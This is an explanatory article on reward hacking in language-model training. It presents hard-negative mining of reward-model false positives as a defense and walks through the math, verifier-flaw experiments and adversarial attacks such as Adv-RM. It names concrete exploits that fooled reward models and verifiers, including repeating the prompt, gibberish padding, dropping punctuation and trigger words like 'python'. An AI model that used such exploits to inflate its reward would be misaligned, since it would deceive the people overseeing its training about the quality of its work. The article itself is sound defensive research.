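# Training on a reward model's own false positives as a defense against reward hacking

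## Reward models, reward hacking and hard negatives

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes responses, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. The scorer is often a *reward model*, a second model that gives each response a number as a stand-in for human judgment, because having people grade every response would cost too much.

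Reward hacking happens when the policy raises the reward model's score without improving its responses, or while making them worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all possible policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Almost any useful reward model therefore leaves some room for hacking, however carefully it is designed.

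One defense against reward hacking is to train on the reward model's false positives. Engineers collect responses that the reward model scored highly, confirm which ones are bad, and add those to the training data as negative examples. This closely resembles *hard-negative mining*, a computer vision practice in which engineers retrain a model on the negative examples it most easily mistakes for positive ones.

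### Preference pairs and policy training

Suppose the prompt is: "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The right answer is 16:15. Here are four responses, with made-up numbers.

| Response | Content | Reward-model score | True quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two lines of correct working, then 16:15 | 2.0 | 9 |
| B | "16:15", nothing else | 0.5 | 7 |
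| C | Long, confident, neatly formatted; dismisses 16:15 as a common mistake and concludes 16:35 | 3.0 | 1 |
| D | "Some time in the afternoon" | −1.0 | 2 |

Response C is a *false positive*: a bad response with a high score.

A reward model learns its scores from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The standard training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which takes the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to be σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes

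loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

For the pair "A over D", the difference in scores is 3.0 and the loss is about 0.05. For "A over C", where C is the false positive, the difference is −1.0 and the loss is about 1.31. The slope of the loss is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second, so the second changes the scores about fifteen times as strongly. The basic argument for mining false positives is that a reward model learns almost nothing from one more example like D.

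Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt matter. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 3.0 for an answer to the question about the train is therefore high only relative to the scores of other answers to that question.

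Policy training then maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate. The problem has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

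If we apply that to the train question, with a starting model that gives each of the four responses a probability of 25% and with β = 1, the probability of C rises to 68% and that of A stays at 25%. The average score rises from 1.1 to 2.6 while the average true quality falls from 4.8 to 3.4, which makes this a small example of reward hacking. Halving β to 0.5 raises the probability of C to 88%.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around. Solved for the score, it reads r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry difference the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss without a separate reward model:

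loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's own implicit scores rank the rejected response higher. Mined negatives can therefore serve as rejected responses for training either a reward model or the policy directly.

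### Three kinds of scorer and their false positives

Some training runs score responses with a *judge*, a language model that accepts, rejects or grades them, instead of a reward model that outputs a single number. Others use a program verifier, which compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. Most training of reasoning models now relies on verifiers, which many researchers thought were hard to game.

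*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a different weakness for reward models, judges and verifiers. A reward model reduces many people's varied judgments to one uncalibrated number, so a response can score well for its confident tone or tidy formatting rather than its quality. A judge has the blind spots of the language model it is built on. A verifier objectively checks something narrow, typically the final answer, but not how the response reached it.

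For a verifier, or a judge that accepts or rejects responses, a false positive is an incorrect response that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, defines the false-positive rate as the probability that a response is accepted given that it is incorrect. The same definition works for a judge that gives grades once someone sets a pass mark.

A reward model's scores have no pass mark or absolute meaning, so the definition has to compare responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful when one response scores higher than another on the reward model under attack but lower on the *gold score*, the measure that an experiment treats as true quality. C meets this condition against A. Two similar responses can also meet it by chance, so in their synthetic experiments they also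 required the response to score above the starting policy's average on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the policy's average on the gold score.

All three scorers could accept Response C. The reward model gives it 3.0, and a judge might approve it for its layout and confident tone. A verifier that extracts the final answer would reject 16:35, but a carelessly written one that searches the whole text for "16:15" would accept the response, because it mentions that time in order to dismiss it.

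Real scorers fail in similar ways, though not all in the same direction. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. When software tests err, they tend to accept wrong code. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that bugs in a verifier can make it accept whole classes of wrong outputs in mathematics, tool calls and code.

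The designer's definition of "good" also determines what counts as a false positive. If sound reasoning is part of the goal, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive too, and a checker of final answers cannot catch it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this on tasks where a program could grade the reasoning exactly. A verifier given only outcomes picked the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

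The errors that matter for the defense are those a policy can learn to exploit. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found similar exploitation without planting a trigger. They trained policies against several mathematics verifiers and had GPT-4o, as a more trusted grader, re-mark responses to 1,000 sampled training questions at every checkpoint. The policy trained against a fine-tuned judge ended up earning reward for a single character such as "{" or for long stretches of meaningless text.

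### Where hard-negative mining comes from

Feeding false positives back into training is much older than reward models for language. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, built a system that moved a small window across a photograph and classified each patch as face or non-face. Faces were few enough to collect, but there were too many non-faces, since almost every square patch of every picture is one. They therefore trained the classifier with a small set of non-faces, ran it on random images, added the patches it had wrongly classified as faces to the training set as new negatives, and trained it again. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy.

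The final training set held 4,150 face patterns and 43,166 non-face patterns. On 301 good-quality mugshots, the detector found 96.3% of the faces with three false alarms. On 23 more varied pictures, it found 79.9% of 149 faces with five false alarms. Sung and Poggio compared classifiers, distance measures and prototypes but not ways of choosing negatives, so it is hard to say how much the boot-strap contributed. Checking a false alarm took almost no effort in their setting, because anybody can see whether a patch contains a face.

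Object detection researchers kept the method and renamed it hard-negative mining. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) trace that history and explain that the method was appealing because some detectors faced 100,000 background patches for every real object, nearly all of them too easy to teach the detector anything. They also report that a form of the loop provably reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Neural networks had no such proof, and practitioners usually ran the loop once. The proof for support vector machines also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas a policy generates new responses as it learns.

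Researchers next applied the idea to image embedding, in which a model turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained such a model on triplets: a photograph, another of the same person, and one of somebody else. A hard negative there is a photograph of somebody else that the model places close to the first. They warned against taking the very hardest negatives from the whole training set, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the selection.

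In text retrieval the items are questions and passages, and the parallel with reward models becomes exact. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a retriever with the basic contrastive loss. For a question q, a relevant passage p⁺, irrelevant passages p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻ and a similarity score s, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(s(q, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ⁻)) ) ].

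The loss is small when the relevant passage scores well above all the others. With a single negative, dividing the numerator and denominator of the fraction by exp(s(q, p⁺)) gives −log σ( s(q, p⁺) − s(q, p⁻) ), which is the Bradley-Terry loss. The question corresponds to the prompt, the relevant passage to the chosen response, and the irrelevant passage to the rejected response.

The choice of negatives made a large difference. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained with 31 negatives per question, all passages that answered other questions, the right answer appeared among the top five results for 52.1% of questions. This rose to 65.0% when they added one hard negative per question, a passage that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer, and let all questions in a training batch share these passages. A second hard negative per question brought no further gain.

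Those hard negatives came from a keyword search. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, instead used the retriever's own current top results, excluding passages known to be relevant, and refreshed them as training went on. They reasoned, in line with the arithmetic of the train example, that a negative with almost no loss produces almost no gradient. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes a loop that had become common practice by then. Researchers train a retriever, collect the hard negatives it produces, discard it, train a new one from scratch on the harder set, and repeat until performance stops improving.

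### A clash of names

In work on verifiers, a "false negative" is a correct response that the verifier rejects. In contrastive learning, for instance in Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, the term means a good item that training uses as a negative, such as a passage that answers the question but that nobody marked as relevant. *Mislabelled negative* is a clearer name for the second case.

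When a checker wrongly rejects a good response, adding that response to the training set as a negative creates a mislabelled negative. Stricter checks can still make this mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of base-model samples that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong.

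### The defense as a loop

Applied to a reward model, mining runs in rounds of five steps:

1. Generate many responses to each prompt, from the policy or from a model trained to attack the reward model.
2. Select those with high scores.
3. Check which of them are bad.
4. Retrain the reward model with the bad ones as rejected responses, each paired with a better response to the same prompt.
5. Optimize the policy against the new reward model, and start again.

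On the train question, selecting the two highest-scoring answers gives C and A. The check has to keep C as a negative and remove A. Without it, one of the two mined negatives is mislabelled, a *contamination rate* of 50%, and retraining teaches the reward model to lower the score of the best answer available. Suppose the check works, and retraining on "A over C" lowers C's score from 3.0 to 0.0 without changing the other scores. Repeating the earlier policy optimization with β = 1 then gives A a probability of 71% and C 10%, and average quality rises to 7.7. In practice, retraining also shifts the scores of responses that nobody has sampled yet.

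Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed the core of this defense in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, under the name "adversarial reward functions". Ordinarily the reward function stays fixed while a capable system looks for its weak points. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that the system rates as high-reward but a human labels as low. They added that this agent has to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They did not build it. Bukharin and colleagues later built a version that replaces the human with a second reward model, and they add that relying on human annotators as the proposal described would be expensive and difficult.

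In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) wrote that better reward models could in principle solve this kind of gaming. They said that whether this would work in practice was one of the biggest open questions about reward modeling, and possibly its greatest weakness.

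## Why high scores select errors

A response can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training a policy on the scores, or keeping the highest-scoring of many responses, selects for both quality and overrating. How much quality suffers depends on what errors the reward model makes.

### Selection in numbers

Suppose that score = quality + error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variance in scores then comes from quality, so a high score is, on average, half quality and half error. Responses that score 3 have an average quality of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and only about 1.7% of them fall below the average quality of all responses.

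Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both averages at zero, it is

E[quality | score = s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If we double the standard deviation of the error to 2, the expected quality at a score of 3 drops to 0.6. High scores therefore overstate quality, more so when the reward model is noisier, but the higher-scoring of two responses still has the higher expected quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this shortfall as a winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated what the item is worth.

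Now suppose 1% of responses contain an exploit, a feature that the reward model badly overrates. These responses have a quality of −1, a bonus of +4 and the same random error as the rest, so their scores centre on 3.

| Responses scoring above | Share carrying the exploit | Average quality if no exploit existed | Average quality with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.32 | 1.09 |
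| 3 | 23% | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.21 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 53% | 2.68 | 0.73 |

Without the exploit, stricter selection always helps. With it, average quality peaks at a threshold of around 3 and then declines while the scores keep rising. (The exploit's share starts to shrink again at thresholds above 6, because the scores of ordinary responses are more spread out and supply more of the extreme values.)

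High-scoring responses are therefore the right place to mine for false positives. An engineer checking responses at random would find one exploit in every hundred, compared with one in every two among responses scoring above 5. But the other half of that group has an average quality of 2.68, which is better than 99% of all responses. Among responses scoring above 3, about three quarters are better than average, so most negatives mined there without a check would be mislabelled. With a check, the number of mislabelled negatives that remain depends on how accurate the check is.

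Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 leaves far fewer responses to check, but it also misses nearly all the false positives in the sample. Out of 10,000 sampled responses, about 218 score above 3, and 50 of those carry the exploit. Only about four score above 5, and two of those carry the exploit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how expected quality changes as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has thin tails, as a normal distribution does, expected quality also grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no ceiling. Suppose the error is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. If its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, expected quality falls back to the population average, because almost every response above the threshold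 is there due to a very large error.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores two open reward models gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, including the one for the realistic responses. This is only partly reassuring, because the favorable result for thin tails assumes that error and quality are independent, which they say seems not to hold in practice. The exploit in the table also violates this assumption, since its bonus always comes with low quality.

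### Over-optimization curves

The rise and fall in the last column of the table also occurs with real reward models. Measuring it takes a very large number of quality labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

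They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

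reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. For best-of-n the curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. The divergence there is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

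Larger reward models had a smaller β, so gold scores fell later and more slowly. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal error cannot produce such curves, because under the formula above expected quality always rises with the score. They attribute the curves mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, which is an exploit as defined in the table.

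*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. The paper fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the share of correct answers, which is harder to dispute than a gold model's score. They sampled up to 512 responses per question from a small Llama model and kept the one that an open reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7% at 512 samples.

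*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists three other possible shapes for this curve: true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later.

More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels.

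Aouad and colleagues derive this law by assuming that whoever picks the comparisons knows nothing about the quality of the responses. Mining breaks this assumption because it picks comparisons where the reward model is probably wrong. Their paper leaves adaptive collection to future work, so we can't use the law to predict how much faster mining could raise the peak. The law still gives a reason to try mining, since ordinary comparisons add so little after the first few thousand.

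### How much each pair changes the reward model

In the train example, a false positive moved the scores far more than an easy negative did. To see why, write Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so that the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(Δ). The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which equals −σ(−Δ). Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with the same weight:

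w = σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ).

The weight w is 0.88 when the rejected response scores 2 points higher than the chosen one, and 0.12 when it scores 2 points lower. The same formula gives the slopes of 0.73 and 0.05 in the train example. DPO also uses this weight, multiplied by β, with the policy's implicit scores in place of r.

Take a batch of 100 pairs. In 90 of them the chosen response is already 2 points ahead, and in the other ten, all mined, the rejected response is 2 points ahead. The 90 ordinary pairs have a total weight of 10.7 and the ten mined pairs 8.8. A tenth of the data thus supplies 45% of the push on the scores. (The effect on the model's parameters also depends on how similar the responses are, because similar pairs push in similar directions and add up.)

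The formula does not account for whether the label is right. Suppose a careless check rejects Response A, the best answer to the train question, and pairs it with the bare answer B as the chosen response. A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, so this mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.82. The genuine correction, "A over C", has a weight of 0.73. The mislabelled pair gets more weight because the reward model was more confident in its correct ranking of A above B than in its incorrect ranking of C above A.

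The weight w is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that the rejected response is the better one. If the model is well calibrated, the higher-scoring response in a pair with w = 0.88 is better 88% of the time, so labelling it as rejected without checking would be wrong 88% of the time. Mining works only where the reward model is badly calibrated, and someone has to verify this.

Mislabelled pairs can also gain influence during training. Once the reward model has learned to score C below A, the weight of the pair "A over C" shrinks. A mislabelled pair that contradicts the rest of the data is harder to fit, so its weight can stay high after the weights of the genuine corrections have shrunk.

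### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

So far, the error has been a fixed property of each response. Some scorers instead make errors that change each time they score the same response, and these tend to cancel out over a long training run. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it repeats. Three studies from 2026 distinguish between these two kinds of error in verifiers. All three use training algorithms that sample a group of responses to each prompt and compare each response's reward with the group average. The difference, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

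Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested errors that do not repeat. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 374 training problems of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and evaluated it on 90 other problems with an accurate verifier. Each time a prompt came up in training, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, inverted every test result for all 16 responses.

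Gupta and Joshi cite this work as showing tolerance of up to 15% noise, and the expanded results extend that somewhat. Compared with a clean score of 0.890, the average loss was under 1 percentage point at every rate tested up to 20%, and 2 points at 30%. These figures are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The loss was clear at 40% and 50% noise, where the best score of each run fell by an average of 8 and 30 points respectively.

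Training tolerates some noise because inverting all the results for a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If each group is inverted with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 20% noise, the average update is 60% as large but points in the same direction.

Noise in individual responses did more harm than noise in whole groups, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. Inverting the results of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. In another experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH-500 score by only about 4 points, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. Plesner and colleagues did not test controlled errors that persist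 from one encounter to the next.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and planted one flaw at a time in the verifier. One of these flaws, accepting any response that contained "python", ruined a policy. The results below are for the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Flaw in the verifier | Correct answers after training |
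|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Repeating false positives were worse. When the verifier wrongly rewarded "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then reasoned mostly correctly, but soon nearly every response earned full reward, which left nothing to learn from, and accuracy plateaued. When the verifier wrongly rewarded "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and then made up a number.

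To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured the average true advantage of responses that contain a trigger, which they call its conditional advantage. They then trained about sixty more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
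| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers correlated with good answers led to plateaus. Triggers correlated with bad answers led to collapse if they were common at the start, and otherwise died out. When the trigger "python" worked 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

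The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm. Accepting answers that were slightly off in only one direction did more harm than accepting them in both directions, even though it led to fewer errors at the start.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Occasional accurate checks may therefore do little against the most damaging exploits.

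Both studies planted their errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the natural flaws in MBPP's test suite. MBPP comes with about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks, rewarding it with the original, leaky tests in one arm and with the extra tests in the other. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, and the main analyses were preregistered.

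The leaky tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two arms ended 0.20 points apart, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, inside the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Zhang then ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth in this share, though the test on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

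These false positives repeated as reliably as "python" did, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Yet the policy did not learn to produce more of them. One reason is that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training on a group with both does not favor the wrong one. The whole reward goes to wrong programs only when every accepted response in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any accepted response.

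The errors also had little in common. In the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made these kinds of mistakes. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on the next, whereas "python" worked on every question. Zhang's models were small and the runs were short, so a stronger policy might still find a general exploit.

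A learned reward model is closer to the "python" case. It normally gives the same response the same score every time, and a bias toward length or confident formatting affects its scores on almost any prompt. The false positives most worth mining are therefore those that share a feature across many prompts, especially a feature the policy already produces fairly often.

Zhang's data also show how hard it is to tell which false positives are real. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded MBPP responses that failed the extra tests first judged 69% of them wrong. That share fell to 60% and then to 48% as human review exposed more faults in the extra tests and in the audit's own rules.

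Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 responses per task and recorded how often a response passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This rate predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Sampling before training is therefore a low-compute way to start looking for exploits, but it can miss those that emerge only during training.

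## Searching for false positives and retraining on them

Sampling from the starting policy finds the false positives it already produces. Finding rarer ones requires a search guided by the reward model. Two methods do this for reward models that output a single number. Adv-RM, by Bukharin and colleagues, trains a separate policy to attack the reward model. REFORM, introduced by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, takes a policy trained to write bad responses and steers it, one token at a time, toward text that the reward model scores highly.

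Both methods then retrain the reward model, using the responses they found as rejected responses. Neither has a person check those responses first, even though a search for high-scoring responses also finds good ones. Adv-RM relies on a second reward model to identify the bad ones, and REFORM relies on the policy having learned to produce bad responses.

### How Adv-RM attacks a reward model

Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from a second reward model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A simple attack would look for responses on which the two models disagree, as long as r₁ is above a threshold T(x), the starting policy's average r₁ score on prompt x. But two models can both like a response and disagree only about how good it is. Bukharin and colleagues therefore gave r₂ much more weight. The attacking policy earns

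r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

r₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ and set the penalty C at 25. Here are some made-up scores, with λ = 10 and T = 0:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Good response that r₁ likes more than r₂ does | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad response that only r₁ overrates | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
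| Bad response that neither model likes | −1 | −2 | 1 | −26 |
| Bad response that both models overrate | 4 | 4 | 0 | −36 |

Simple disagreement would favor the second row, a good response, whereas the weighted version favors the third, a real false positive. With λ this large, the attacker mostly learns to write responses that the second model scores low, while keeping the first model's score just above average.

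The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with ordinary reinforcement learning. Bukharin and colleagues collected the responses it wrote during training and kept those that passed two tests. First, r₁ had to be above the threshold. Second, the weighted difference r₁ − λr₂ had to be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's responses. If those differences were normally distributed, about one in 40 of the starting policy's responses would pass the second test.

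Each response that passed became the rejected half of a preference pair. The chosen half was an ordinary response to the same prompt, picked from those with above-average r₁ scores to avoid poor ones. In every pair the rejected response had the higher r₁ score, so the weight w was above 0.5 on the old reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model the same way and added what they found to the data. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

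### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy. Four raters compared 50 attacks per method with ordinary responses, without knowing which method had produced each response. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking response and the rater preferred the ordinary one.

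| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM, human raters | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary over-optimization, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures have standard errors of about 5 percentage points, except for the 100% figure. That figure comes from 50 successes out of 50, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

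Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation. All three tricks work on almost any prompt, as the trigger "python" did in the experiments with planted flaws, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

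The human ratings also limit the share of mined negatives that could be mislabelled to about a fifth for the two Nemotron models. Raters did not prefer the ordinary response in 17% and 21% of cases, including cases where they found the two responses equally good.

As a judge, Llama 405B recognized 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people recognized 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool judges too. They also required the judge to give the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped, which lowers its recognition rate. An engineer who used this judge to check mined responses would have discarded most of the genuine false positives.

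The last column of the table gives results without a dedicated attacker. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times as long as was best for quality, and used its responses as attacks. Most were decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. In a synthetic version of the experiment, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score, only 7.6% of these responses on test prompts met the basic definition of a successful attack. Mining them without a check would have given a contamination rate above 90%. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, although it had four attempts per prompt and used the one with the largest weighted difference.

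When Bukharin and colleagues removed parts of the method in ablations, they found that its success depended heavily on the details of the attacker's reward. On the strict definition, which requires a gold score far below normal, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. The success rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the extra weight on r₂, and zero without the threshold. With the made-up scores, removing the threshold would let the bad response that both models score low receive a reward of −1 + 20 = 19, almost as much as the false positive. This may be why the threshold matters so much, since text that every model scores low is easy to write but useless as a correction.

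### When disagreement is informative

Adv-RM needs no human labels because it treats disagreement between two reward models as a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption with two reward models that differed only in the random order of their training data. On responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. On responses from the attacking policy, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variance in quality.

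Disagreement therefore helps identify extreme responses but is nearly useless for ranking ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing a policy for disagreement throughout its training, as some methods do, mostly adds noise. For the same reason, the 1.96 cutoff would be a poor filter for responses from an ordinary policy, because the few that passed it would do so largely by chance and many of them would be good.

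### What retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the retrained reward models. In the synthetic experiment, the gold score barely fell as training continued, and responses did not grow much longer. The policy's best gold score was only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. It was also more stable than with RRM, which takes negatives from responses to other prompts, though RRM also performed well.

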